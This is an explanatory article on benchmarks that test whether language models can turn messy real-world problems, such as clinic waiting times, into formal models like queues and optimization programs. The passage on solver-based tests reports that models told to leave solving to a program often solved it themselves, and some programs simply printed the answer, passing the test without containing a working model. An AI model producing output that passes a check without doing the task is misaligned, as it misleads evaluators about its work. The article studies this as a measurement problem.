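# Testing whether language models can formulate the right formal model for a messy problem

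## What formulating a problem involves

Problem formulation means turning a situation described in ordinary words into a formal model, a precise representation that people or computers can analyze, such as a set of equations, a statistical model, a game or a software specification. It includes deciding what the question is, which quantities matter and what to ignore. Researchers now test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this as well as the calculation that follows.

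If the managers of a hospital clinic ask for "shorter waits", they are posing a messy problem. They have not named a method or given most of the facts, and the word "wait" is ambiguous. Several quite different formal models fit the request.

One of them is a queue. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Physician-Customized Strategies for Reducing Outpatient Waiting Time in South Korea*, took waiting to mean minutes in the waiting room of a Seoul hospital and asked how likely a patient was to wait more than half an hour. They treated each physician as a single server. Patients arrive at random, λ of them an hour on average, and consultations vary in length around an average that lets the physician see μ an hour. Under those assumptions the chance of waiting longer than x hours is

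P(wait > x) = (λ/μ) · e^(−(μ − λ)x)

For example, if a physician can see six patients an hour and five arrive, about 51 percent of them will wait more than half an hour. If arrivals fall by a tenth, to 4.5 an hour, about 35 percent will. In the queueing model, then, waits depend on load, and near full capacity a small change in load has a large effect. The model also assumes that patients arrive at random, although the clinic runs on appointments.

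A manager could also use the same records to test statistically which features of a session are associated with long waits. Using 542 sessions from 55 physicians, Lee and colleagues tested seven features, including the weekday, a late start, the number of walk-ins and the share of first-time patients. None had a significant effect, either across the three departments together or within any one of them. A manager who had asked only this question would have concluded that there was nothing to adjust.

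In Portugal, complaints about waiting are often about the days spent on a waiting list for an appointment. *A Scheduling Optimization Approach to Reduce Outpatient Waiting Times for Specialists* (Moura and Pinho, 2025) reports that this wait averaged 83.6 days for a first appointment in 2019. It addresses the wait with an optimization model, which has three parts: decision variables (what to choose), an objective (what to maximize or minimize) and constraints (what limits the choice). The main decision variables are yes-or-no choices about whether a patient sees a particular doctor at a particular hospital in a particular half-day. The objective is to maximize the total days already waited by the patients who get appointments, which favors those who have waited longest. The constraints limit how many appointments each doctor can have and how many consulting rooms each hospital can use, and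 they allow each patient at most one appointment.

This time the answer is a timetable. Moura and Pinho treat the supply of doctors as fixed, assume that patients will travel to any hospital in the region, and rank patients by how long they have waited, without accounting for how ill they are. They also wanted long waiters to be seen sooner, but the sum they maximize is the same whether a patient is scheduled for the first day of the planning period or the last.

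Other formulations are possible. In *Resource Allocation and Outpatient Appointment Scheduling Using Simulation Optimization*, Lin, Ling and Yeung (2017) considered staff overtime and crowding in the waiting area as well as patients' waiting time, so they had to count the visitors accompanying each patient. Improving the result under one formal model can even worsen it under another. For example, booking fewer patients into each session shortens the wait at the clinic but lengthens the wait for an appointment.

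### The modeling cycle

Teachers of applied mathematics describe the whole process as a cycle. Bliss, Libertini and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for Assessment & Instruction in Mathematical Modeling Education*, give a standard account, which divides naturally into seven steps:

1. Identify the question. Does the clinic care about minutes in the waiting room or days on the list?
2. Choose the quantities: arrival rates and consultation speeds, say, or patients, doctors and rooms.
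3. Make assumptions about what to keep and what to ignore, such as random arrivals or patients who will travel.
4. Build the formal model by writing down the formula or the optimization program.
5. Solve it.
6. Check the result against the situation. Does the timetable make sense to the people who have to run it?
7. Revise, going back as far as necessary.

Steps 1 to 4 are formulation, as is any part of them that step 7 reopens. Step 5 is solving, and solvers now do much of it. A solver is software that computes the answer to a formal model once somebody has written the model down. *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Gurobi, a commercial solver for optimization problems.

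Bliss and colleagues leave their components unnumbered because modelers move back and forth between them. Lee and colleagues did this in the Seoul study. When the department-wide statistics showed nothing, they changed the unit of analysis to the individual physician and looked for ways to move patients between, for example, mornings and afternoons while holding each physician's total constant. Using the queueing formula, they calculated that these moves would reduce the probability of a long wait by 30 percent on average for the 21 physicians with enough sessions and enough long waits to analyze.

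It also shows how hard step 6 can be. The hospital had no direct record of how fast each physician worked, so Lee and colleagues inferred the speed by working the formula backwards from the share of patients who had waited over half an hour. The formula then reproduces that share automatically, so the match doesn't test whether patients arrive at random.

Researchers draw the boundary of formulation in different places. Bliss and colleagues put writing the equations and solving them into one component, "do the math", which doesn't make the distinction that a test of formulation most needs. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which grades language models on contest problems, uses seven stages and calls only one of them "problem formulation". That stage covers defining inputs, outputs, target variables, constraints and scope. Identifying the problem, developing assumptions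 and constructing the formal model are separate stages with separate scores. The paper's "formulation" score therefore covers only one of the four stages that come before solving, and may not measure the same thing as a "formulation" score from elsewhere.

### What mathematics tests leave out

An ordinary mathematics test begins at or near step 5. Bliss and colleagues illustrate this with pretzels. "Compute 6 + 3" is a bare mathematics problem. If Jim has six pretzels and Suzy has three, and the question is how many they have together, it is a word problem, but the pupil still gets only the numbers needed, and there is one right answer. It becomes a modeling problem when the pupil has to decide how many pretzels to pack for a family picnic, and so must consider who is coming, how much each person eats and what other food there will be. The addition is no harder, but the pupil now has to formulate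 the problem, which the examiner had already done in the first two versions.

The same holds at the doctoral level. Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* that neither exam-style mathematics nor theorem proving can adequately test modeling. They gave six language models graduate coursework from Columbia University. All six scored lowest on the problems classed as modeling, but there were only 11 of these, and GPT-4o, one of the six, graded all the answers, including its own. Even these problems begin after some of the modeling has been done. The paper's sample problem opens by asking the student to consider a queueing system, so the student doesn't have to work out that a queue is the right model for the situation.

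The pattern has a practical cause. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favor tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. If a task is precisely specified, somebody has already formulated it, at least in large part. Qian, Du and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize well-posed problems without context in *ModelingAgent*, and turn to modeling contests, where several answers can be valid.

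In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that had been open for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. People had already written the exact statement to be proved. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude is of a version already in a public library of computer-checkable mathematics, which experts had vetted separately. They vetted it because proof-checking software will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

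In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They were considering whether AI can automate AI research, and their early evidence is that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Reviewers can reject a paper for many reasons besides a badly chosen problem, so the rejections support the general contrast better than they support any particular claim about formulation.

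### Three abilities under one name

Researchers who say they are testing formulation may be testing any of three abilities.

The most common task is translating a complete description into mathematics. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines optimization modeling as turning a text into decision variables x, an objective f(x) to minimize, and constraints of the form g(x) ≤ 0 or h(x) = 0. Its example is a power company deciding which generating units to run over five hours. The text mentions a cost for switching a unit on. To include that cost, the formal model needs a variable y that the text never names. This variable must equal 1 whenever a unit is on this hour and was off the hour before. With u equal to 1 for a running unit and 0 otherwise, the constraint is y(t) ≥ u(t) − u(t−1).

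Translation takes more than replacing words with symbols, and it is easy to get slightly wrong. For example, the description requires spare output from the plants selected to run, but the answer printed beside it adds up the spare capacity of every plant, including any that are switched off.

A complete description can still have more than one correct translation. Huang and colleagues note that "the car starts with an initial velocity of zero" can become y′(0) = 0 or v(0) = 0, depending on whether the modeler tracks position or velocity. These equations are equivalent, but a change of notation can't turn the clinic's queue model into its timetable model.

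Choosing assumptions when the description is incomplete is a separate ability. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a description formulation-complete if every plausible way of filling its gaps leads to the same structure of objective, constraints and variables, and formulation-incomplete otherwise. For example, a customer might ask for a courier's route without mentioning whether the courier must return to the starting point. A language model that assumes a round trip has changed the constraints without telling anyone. Some apparent gaps are harmless. Stating that a factory has 15,000 production hours available already implies an upper limit, but stating that demand is 1,000 units leaves open whether the factory must meet it exactly or may deliver some units late. *SAILOR* (2026) concerns missing numbers, which earlier benchmarks exclude by design.

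Ge and colleagues give credit for asking about missing information or openly checking an assumption. This works when the customer knows the answer. Often nobody does, and the modeler has to choose a defensible assumption and state it. For this reason, school materials such as Kendall Hunt's *Mathematical Modeling Prompts* accept a range of assumptions and answers. A language model could be good at asking questions but poor at choosing assumptions, or the reverse.

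The remaining ability is problem recognition, which means seeing what kind of problem a situation presents without being told. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gives language models raw workplace material and a routine-looking request. In one scenario, sales staff keep skipping data entry when they hand customers over to colleagues, and three attempts to improve the process have failed. The intended reading is that accurate records weaken the sales staff's position over commissions, so they have good reason to leave the form blank. The right formal model is therefore a game, in which people with their own interests respond to the rules. Simplifying the form, the obvious next attempt, would leave the staff's incentive in place even if the redesign were flawless. Maloo finds that language models can often explain such a concept on request and still fail to apply it unprompted, an early sign that a model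 can have one of these abilities without another.

The clinic could supply a test of translation, of choosing assumptions and of recognition. In a translation test, the language model would be given the doctors, rooms, duty hours and the rule that patients who have waited a long time go first, and asked for an optimization program. If the prompt didn't say whether patients will travel to another hospital, this would become a test of choosing assumptions. In a recognition test, the model would be given a year of complaints and appointment logs and asked for a memo to the director.

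A tester must first choose which of these abilities to test, because the choice determines what counts as a good answer. When the problem description is complete, a solver can often compute a number from the submitted formal model, and the tester can compare it with a known result. For the other two abilities, the tester usually needs a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another language model uses to grade the answer. One of Liu and colleagues' criteria is whether a solution states its assumptions about measurement noise and acknowledges their limits. COMAP, a consortium that runs modeling contests, warns teachers that such grading is harder than marking ordinary mathematics, where the few valid approaches all lead to the same answer.

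Any of these tests can also suffer from contamination, which occurs when test problems or their solutions appear in a language model's training data. Kumar and colleagues started with 175 course problems and kept only 71, largely because solutions to the classical ones are easy to find online. In a formulation test, copied answers aren't the only danger. Courier routes and hospital queues are standard examples with standard equations, and a language model trained on enough of them can produce those equations whether or not they suit the clinic in question.

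## Separating formulation errors from solving errors

Even when a language model has never seen a test problem, its final answer doesn't show how well it formulated the problem. In the clinic where five patients arrive an hour and the physician can see six, the queueing formula puts the chance of waiting more than half an hour at about 51 percent. A language model that answers 61 percent may have written the right formula and then forgotten to multiply by λ/μ, which is a calculation error. Or it may have counted the consultation as part of the wait, which is a formulation error. The correct formula for that longer time is e^(−(μ − λ)x), without the factor λ/μ, and it gives 61 percent.

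Researchers have three main ways to tell formulation errors from solving errors, though none separates them cleanly. They can hand the calculation to a solver, so that the language model only has to write the formal model. They can ask for only the formal model and grade it. Or they can pose the same mathematical problem twice, once on its own and once inside a story, and compare the scores.

### Handing the calculation to a solver

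Mamo, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in 2024, uses solvers to compute answers from the language model's formulations. Its 1,209 questions consist of 346 on ordinary differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time, and 863 on optimization (652 at high-school level and 211 at undergraduate level). The optimization problems are linear programs, in which the objective and constraints only add up multiples of the variables, and mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must also be whole numbers. The language model writes either Python code that calls a differential-equation solver or a file that an optimization solver can read. The solver's numerical answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer within a small rounding tolerance.

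GPT-4o scored 87 percent on the easy optimization problems and 23 percent on the complex ones. The best score on the complex problems was o1-preview's 36 percent. These scores are now out of date, but later tests still use the same design.

Once arithmetic errors are ruled out, a wrong number points to an error in the formal model or in the code that expresses it. Huang and colleagues tried to remove coding errors too, by having a language model repair programs that would not run. The repairer saw the code but not the question, so it had little chance to improve the formulation. The repairs barely changed the scores of strong language models. But GPT-3.5-turbo's score on the simplest differential equations rose from 16 to 45 percent when GPT-4 did the repairs, so its original score mostly reflected weak Python. Coding errors matter less in newer systems. *SemOPT* (2026) classifies 40 errors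 that remained after an optimization system had corrected its own work. Twenty-eight were in the mathematical formulation, nine in the choice of modeling strategy, and only three in the solver code.

However, Mamo removes much of the difficulty of formulating a messy problem. The prompt tells the language model that it is an expert in differential equations or in linear programming, so it doesn't have to work out what kind of problem it has been given. The optimization prompt also includes three worked examples. Many of the questions began as equations with random numbers, and GPT-4 then wrote a story around them. Such a story tends to contain exactly the numbers that the equations need, and the language model only has to reverse the process. Every question must also have a single numerical answer that the solver can output directly, which rules out situations with several defensible answers.

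A matching number doesn't prove that the formal model is right, either. Huang and colleagues estimate that a guess would land close to the right answer about 3 percent of the time for differential equations and 7 percent for optimization. Those estimates apply to random guesses, not to answers computed from a flawed formal model. In one of their examples, the task is to find the largest x + y in whole numbers, where x + y ≤ 20, x ≥ y, x lies between 0 and 10, and y lies between 0 and 5. The optimum is 15 (the paper prints 10), at x = 10 and y = 5. If a language model leaves out both x + y ≤ 20 and x ≥ y, the optimum is still 15. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) likewise describes a program that reaches a perfect optimum with only half the required constraints.

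### Grading the formal model by itself

A tester can avoid solvers by asking for the expression and grading it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, did this with school word problems. In one, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. They posed it in four ways:

- the ordinary question, with the answer 10;
- the bare calculation, 12 × (50/60);
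- the story, with the expression 12 × (50/60) as the answer;
- the story with x dollars and y minutes, with x × (y/60) as the answer.

The language models, versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with up to 32 billion parameters, first had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They made more errors on the bare calculation than on either kind of expression. When they could reason step by step, accuracy rose by an average of 59 percentage points on the calculation but only 7 on the expressions with letters. A researcher who saw only the final answers could easily have concluded that the language models didn't understand the stories, when most of their errors came from arithmetic.

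Cheng and colleagues also looked for separate formulation and calculation steps inside Llama 3 8B, using very simple problems. The operation, such as plus or minus, became detectable around the 13th layer, and the calculation began around the 18th. When they replaced the internal state for "add" with the one for "subtract", the answer for the numbers 5 and 3 changed from 8 to 2. So the distinction between formulating and calculating is useful for grading and also seems to reflect how the model works, at least for problems of one or two steps.

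These stories were easy to formulate, and those from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, contain no irrelevant information. Even so, the largest Qwen model wrote the correct expression with letters in only 77 percent of cases.

### The same problem, bare and in a story

Results differ on harder mathematics. In *From Abstract to Contextual*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems as stories and tested 61 language models on both versions. The problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school competition, and from MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems. The benchmark is called ContextMATH in the paper and CORE-MATH in its ICLR conference record.

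The bare version acts as a control. If a language model solves the bare version but fails the story version, it probably didn't fail because it couldn't do the mathematics.

There are two kinds of rewriting. Scenario Grounding puts the problem into a realistic setting and leaves the conditions explicit. Complexity Scaling, which the researchers applied only to the AIME problems, also makes the solver work out some conditions from small sub-problems. One original problem concerns triples of positive integers up to 3⁶, or 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 3⁷. In the grounded version, the integers become the values of three components in an energy system, none above 729. In the scaled version, they become the step counts of three drones, which must stay below an unnamed power of 3 that allows 250 steps but not 2,000. Since 729 is the only power of 3 between those numbers, the solver can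 work out the limit.

Another language model, o1-mini, drafted the stories, and three experts with backgrounds in competitive mathematics checked that each was equivalent to its original. Exact equivalence is hard to achieve. In the published drone story, "below" excludes the value 729, which the original allows. This removes 12,313 triples, so a language model that took the story literally would get a different answer from the original's.

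On the grounded stories, scores fell by an average of 13 points for both open and proprietary language models. On the scaled stories, Cao and colleagues report falls of 34 points for open models and 20 for proprietary ones. The gap between the two groups is probably smaller, because the 34-point figure appears to use a baseline that includes the easier MATH-500 problems, which have no scaled version. For the 28 open models in the paper's main results, the fall on AIME problems alone is about 26 points.

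GPT-5, the strongest system tested, solved 90 percent of the bare problems in both years. It solved 83 percent of the grounded stories for 2024 and 80 percent for 2025, and 80 and 67 percent of the scaled ones. Each set has 30 problems, so GPT-5 solved only two fewer problems in 2024 and three fewer in 2025 when they were grounded. That would be weak evidence on its own, but most of the other language models' scores fell too, and two further sets of stories for 2024 gave similar results.

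The comparison doesn't show that formulation accounts for the whole drop in scores. AIME problems and their solutions are public, so memorization may have raised scores on the bare versions. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people's performance also varies between problems with the same mathematical structure but different wording, so some sensitivity to the story is not unique to machines.

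### Does a hidden sub-problem test formulation?

In another scaled story, Cao and colleagues replace "25 indicator lights" with the information that the lights form exactly 300 distinct pairs. If there are n lights, each can pair with n − 1 others, and this counts every pair twice. So

n(n − 1)/2 = 300

which gives n² − n − 600 = 0, or (n − 25)(n + 24) = 0. The number of lights must be 25. Only now can the original problem start.

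The formulation step is turning "distinct pairs" into n(n − 1)/2. Solving the quadratic equation is a separate step, which should be easy for any model that can do AIME problems. Counting pairs is also an odd way to find the number of lights, since anyone who could count the pairs could have counted the lights. The instructions to o1-mini explicitly call for increased difficulty and irrelevant details. One sample disguise in the instructions describes 16 as the smallest integer whose factorial is divisible by 2¹⁵, which is a number-theory exercise.

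The larger fall on scaled stories therefore reflects extra translation, extra solving and more distraction. The 13-point fall on grounded stories is a better estimate of the effect of the story alone. To keep the hidden conditions, a tester could accept a formal model that leaves n(n − 1)/2 = 300 unsolved and have a solver find n.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Cao and colleagues also graded formulation directly by asking 11 of the language models, in a separate prompt, to strip away the story and write down only the mathematical problem. The language model o1-mini, again used as the judge, then graded whether each result was equivalent to the original problem. It agreed with human graders in over 90 percent of the cases they checked. GPT-5 formulated 81.4 percent of the stories correctly, averaged over the five sets.

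They then related formulation to the final answers. Let F mean that the formulation is correct and R that the final answer is correct.

- Necessity is P(F | R), the proportion of correctly answered stories that the language model also formulated correctly.
- Sufficiency is P(R | F), the proportion of correctly formulated stories that it also answered correctly.

GPT-5's necessity was 85.6 percent and its sufficiency 82.7 percent, so even when it formulated a problem correctly, it got about one answer in six wrong.

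The published percentages for GPT-5 correspond to whole numbers of problems, so the counts for the 120 AIME stories can be worked out:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right formulation | 78 | 17 | 95 |
| Wrong formulation | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 93 | 27 | 120 |

On these stories, sufficiency is 78/95, or 82 percent, and necessity is 78/93, or 84 percent. But GPT-5 formulated 79 percent of all the stories correctly, only slightly less than the 84 percent among those it answered correctly. It also correctly answered 15 of the 25 stories whose formulation the judge had marked wrong. Cao and colleagues call correct formulation a prerequisite for success, but these counts don't support that for GPT-5. The link is stronger for smaller language models. Qwen3-4B formulated 62 percent of all the stories correctly, and 79 percent of those it answered correctly.

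Some of the 15 may be the judge's mistakes. Others could occur because GPT-5 wrote the formulation and the answer in separate runs, so it could misread a story when formulating the problem and read it correctly when answering.

As further evidence for their view, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors that three language models made on stories whose bare versions the models had solved. About 80 percent were formulation errors. This selection leaves out most problems that were too hard to solve, so the share among all failures must be lower. Errors can also come from flaws in the stories. In the paper's main example, a straight track runs along one edge of each of two rectangular platforms. On the first platform, the track joins a back corner to a front corner, and the story counts this edge as the platform's length. On the second, which is "184 meters long and 17 meters wide", the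 track joins the two front corners. DeepSeek-R1 took this front edge to be the 17-meter width, which is consistent with the first platform. The original problem requires 184 meters for that edge, so the analysis counts the answer as a misinterpretation.

Cao and colleagues tested whether training on formulation helps. They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models to turn stories back into the original problems, then passed the output to another Qwen3 to solve. With the 14-billion-parameter version in both roles, accuracy fell from 56 percent to 25 percent after this training. Solving the stories without a separate formulation step gave 58 percent. Training on stories together with full solutions did help, and on the grounded AIME 2024 stories it gave better results than training on bare problems alone. The researchers conclude that formulation is hard to learn from pairs of stories and problems.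 This may be because the pairs show the finished formulation but not the reasoning that leads to it.

### When writing the formal model is harder than answering

Solver-based tests assume that a language model that understands a problem can write it down for a solver. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on tasks such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone's calendar or planning a trip using only direct flights. Six language models each tackled four datasets, both by giving the answer directly and by writing a program to find it, either in ordinary Python or for the constraint solver Z3.

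Writing the program did worse in 15 of the 24 combinations of language model and dataset, according to the paper's abstract, although the breakdown in its results adds up to 16. This happened even though the language models could revise a program up to five times if it crashed or found no plan.

A language model that finds a valid meeting time has presumably understood the constraints. If it then fails to write a working program for the same task, a solver-based test records a formulation failure, even though the model may not have misunderstood the problem. A low score on such a test could mean either that the model misread the problem or that it is bad at expressing it in the required language.

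Many of the failures were real formulation errors, though. The researchers read a sample of failed programs and found that most had defined a constraint wrongly, for example by treating a start time as an end time. Such a program runs without an error message but returns a plan that breaks the rules.

Using a solver can improve accuracy on larger problems. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on ten standard kinds of optimization problem in increasing sizes. As the problems grew, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed accurate with a solver but got much worse when they reasoned in text alone. The small model Qwen3-4B did better without the solver on small problems, but only about a quarter to a third of its programs ran at all. Amonkar and colleagues, by contrast, found that programs also failed more often as the number of constraints grew. The results probably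 differ because the problems grew in different ways. Adding cities to a delivery route lengthens the table of distances but keeps the same few constraints, whereas adding conditions to a calendar gives the language model more to translate.

A high score can also be misleading. In a follow-up, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning that three newer language models wrote before their programs. Although told to leave the solving to the program, the models did some of it themselves in 85 percent of 2,000 cases, and usually reached a complete answer. Most of the programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 9 percent of those that ran took at least part of it from the reasoning. Some of these just printed the answer, and the 26 that printed the right one all passed the test without containing a working formal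 model.

As a remedy, they replaced the names, times and places in the problem with placeholders, such as Person1 and T1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This removed 97 percent of the solving from the reasoning, with no loss of accuracy. It also prevents the program from printing a memorized or precomputed answer. Cheng and colleagues did something similar by writing x dollars and y minutes. The method works only when the values can be separated neatly from the structure of the problem, as they can in a calendar. The placeholders also have different labels for clock times, durations and locations, which tell the language model what kind of quantity each one is. In a messy problem like the clinic's, somebody would have to decide which quantities matter before replacing them, and that decision is part of the formulation.

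## Turning operations-research descriptions into optimization models

Most tests of formulation use problems from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that helps organizations decide what to make, where to send it and whom to schedule. These problems suit testers because the formal model always consists of decision variables, an objective and constraints, and a solver can compute a numerical answer from it. Solvers already work well on the linear problems that make up most of the tests, so formulation is the obvious step to automate next.

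There is also demand for language models that can reliably write formal models, because they would let people without advanced training use solvers such as Gurobi. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 81 percent of Gurobi's users held advanced degrees.

### A small example

Suppose a workshop has 4 machine-hours. Each unit of product A or B takes one hour to make. A earns 3 per unit and B earns 2. The workshop can sell at most 3 units of A and 2 of B. How much of each should it make?

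The decision variables are the quantities, a and b. The objective is to maximize 3a + 2b, and the constraints are

- a + b ≤ 4 (machine-hours)
- a ≤ 3 and b ≤ 2 (sales)
- a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

The last line is not in the description, because no reader needs telling that a workshop can't make a negative number of products.

An hour earns 3 on product A and 2 on product B, so the workshop should make all the A it can sell and spend the remaining hour on B. That gives 3 of A, 1 of B and earnings of 11. No plan does better, because the objective 3a + 2b equals 2(a + b) + a, where the first term can't exceed 8 and the second can't exceed 3.

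The description also doesn't specify whether the quantities must be whole numbers. This makes no difference here, but with four and a half machine-hours, the formal model's solution would include one and a half units of B, which is possible if B is paint but not if B is a table.

### Constraints that the description doesn't spell out

Real descriptions leave much more to the reader's knowledge of the trade. In Xiao and colleagues' example of the power company, the text says that a generating unit's output can lie anywhere between a minimum and a maximum when the unit is on. It doesn't say what an "off" unit produces. The formal model has to, and it does so by multiplying both limits by the variable u, which is 1 for a running unit and 0 otherwise:

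P_min · u ≤ x ≤ P_max · u

If the limits are 100 and 300 megawatts, a running unit must produce between 100 and 300, and a unit that is off must produce exactly 0. If a language model copies the limits without multiplying them by the on/off variable u, its formulation lets units supply power while switched off, so the company never has to pay to start them.

The printed answer gets the requirement for spare output wrong. This constraint needs the same u, and the sum of (P_max · u − x) over all units must be at least R, the reserve needed.

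In the first hour, the startup rule, y(t) ≥ u(t) − u(t−1), depends on which units were running in the hour before the plan begins, which the description omits. If none were running, the company pays a startup cost for every unit it uses in the first hour, and if all were running, it pays no startup costs that hour.

Some of this knowledge is about which variables should exist. *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that can ship goods only between certain pairs of cities. A language model working step by step may create a shipment variable for every pair, including one from a city to itself, and the program then crashes when it looks up a route that doesn't exist.

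### The main test sets

NL4Opt, the earliest of the standard sets, began as a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. Entrants first had to identify the phrases naming the objective, constraints and variables, then build the formal model from them. Its problems are mostly small linear programs like the workshop's. Each later set added something NL4Opt lacked.

| Test set | Problems | What it added |
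|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | A shared task and a common set of problems |
| ComplexOR | 37 | Industrial and academic cases, with the numbers kept out of the text |
| NLP4LP | 269 | More problems of that kind, from textbooks and lecture notes |
| IndustryOR | 100 | Cases from several industries, at three levels of difficulty |
| OptiBench | 605 | Nonlinear problems and tables of data |
| OptMATH | 166 | Much longer descriptions and more types of problem |
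| RetailOpt-190 | 190 | Several constraints that limit the answer at the same time |

Mamo, the solver-based benchmark described earlier, belongs to the same family. Benchmark names and sizes vary between papers. The reported size of NLP4LP ranges from 52 to 355 problems, and Xiao and colleagues use "OptiBench" for a different set of 816 problems and call the 605-problem set ReSocratic.

Tables can make formulation harder than it is in the workshop problem, because their numbers may determine the constraints without appearing in them. *OptiBench Meets ReSocratic* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an OptiBench problem that gives the driving times between six cities and asks for the fewest fire stations that put every city within 15 minutes of one. The 36 driving times need not appear in the formal model, since they only determine which cities could serve which. Only Cities 1 and 2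 are within 15 minutes of City 1, so if x is 1 for a city with a station and 0 for a city without one, City 1's constraint is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Stations in Cities 2 and 4 are enough for all six cities.

ComplexOR and NLP4LP differ from the other early sets in a more basic way. Xiao and colleagues distinguish concrete modeling, in which the text contains the numbers, from abstract modeling, in which the text gives only the structure and the numbers arrive separately. The workshop's formal model above is concrete. In an abstract version, product i earns pᵢ, takes hᵢ hours and sells at most dᵢ units, and the workshop has H hours:

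maximize Σ pᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ hᵢxᵢ ≤ H and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ dᵢ

This model works for two products or two thousand, and the workshop can reuse it every week with new data. Xiao and colleagues say companies mostly use such models for this reason, although most research uses concrete problems.

### Scores in 2026

Scores are hard to compare because the original sets contain many errors, which researchers handle differently. Xiao and colleagues had experts check the sets and found faults in at least 54 percent of IndustryOR. Some researchers delete the faulty problems, which leaves 42 in the version that *SAILOR* uses. Others use a corrected release that still has 100, as *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) does. A score "on IndustryOR" can therefore refer to at least three different tests.

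Zhao and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison on cleaned versions. They trained SAGE, a language model with 14 billion parameters, to choose a modeling strategy before writing any equations. The table shows the percentage of problems that SAGE and the best general-purpose language model in the comparison got right on the first attempt.

| Cleaned test set | SAGE | Best general-purpose language model |
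|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 94.3 | 89.2 (GPT-4o) |
| NLP4LP | 98.9 | 89.9 (GPT-4o) |
| OptiBench | 93.8 | 85.1 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| IndustryOR | 69.0 | 66.7 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| ComplexOR | 61.1 | 55.6 (DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) |
| OptMATH | 45.8 | 40.4 (DeepSeek-V3) |

The easy sets are nearly solved. On the harder ones, SAGE's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is less impressive than it looks. The percentages fit test sets of 42 problems for IndustryOR and 18 for ComplexOR, so SAGE won by one problem on each. Its nine-problem lead on OptMATH is better evidence, but SAGE trained on problems from the same collections as the IndustryOR and OptMATH tests.

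With 16 attempts per problem, SAGE found at least one right answer for 71 percent of OptMATH problems. So it can often write a correct formal model even when its first attempt fails. A client with no answer key would still have to work out which of the 16 answers to trust.

The general-purpose language models in that table date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on at least some of the hard sets. In *OptiAgent* (2026), GPT-5.4 alone scored 83 percent on ComplexOR, and the paper's own system, in which several agents revise the formal model, solved every problem. *ORPilot* (2026), a tool that guides a language model through the modeling process, scored 75 percent on a 100-problem version of IndustryOR with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74 percent with DeepSeek-Reasoner, and 46 percent with GPT-4o. Most of the improvement therefore came from the language model rather than the tool.

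However, scores from different papers can't be combined into a ranking. GPT-5.4 scored 80 percent on NLP4LP in *OptiAgent*, ten points below GPT-4o's score in Zhao and colleagues' table, though GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be the weaker modeler. GPT-4o's score on a cleaned NL4Opt was 61 percent in Xiao and colleagues' survey and 89 percent in Zhao and colleagues' paper. Prompts, rounding rules and the selection of problems vary between papers, and together they can change scores as much as a new generation of language models does.

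Scores on RetailOpt-190 are much lower. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Claude Opus formulated 22.6 percent of the problems correctly. A repair method called ReLoop, which changes a number in a constraint and checks whether the optimum changes, raised this to 31.1 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced programs with a feasible solution for 91.1 percent of the problems, but formulated only one of the 190 correctly (0.5 percent). People checked the answer key by hand, so errors in it are unlikely to explain the low scores. The problems are also built so that several constraints limit the optimum at once, so leaving one out tends to change the answer. In an easier set, the same omission might go unnoticed. This stricter marking probably explains some of the gap between 31 percent here and 90 percent elsewhere.

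### Data that needs work first

Even in the abstract sets, the numbers supplied are usually the ones the formal model needs. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites problems from NLP4LP and Mamo so that this no longer holds. In the workshop example, the data might include last year's sales limits alongside this year's, prices and costs instead of earnings, or past weeks' demand instead of next week's.

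Liu, Atarashi and colleagues tested ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best scores reached only 0.77 out of 1. An answer that is 10 percent off still earns 0.9, so the share of exactly right answers is no higher than the score.

Irrelevant data had little effect on scores until the researchers added columns that resembled the relevant ones, which made scores fall. When a total had to come from several components, the language models often wrote a separate constraint for each component instead of adding them up. They also sometimes forecast a value correctly and then failed to use it.

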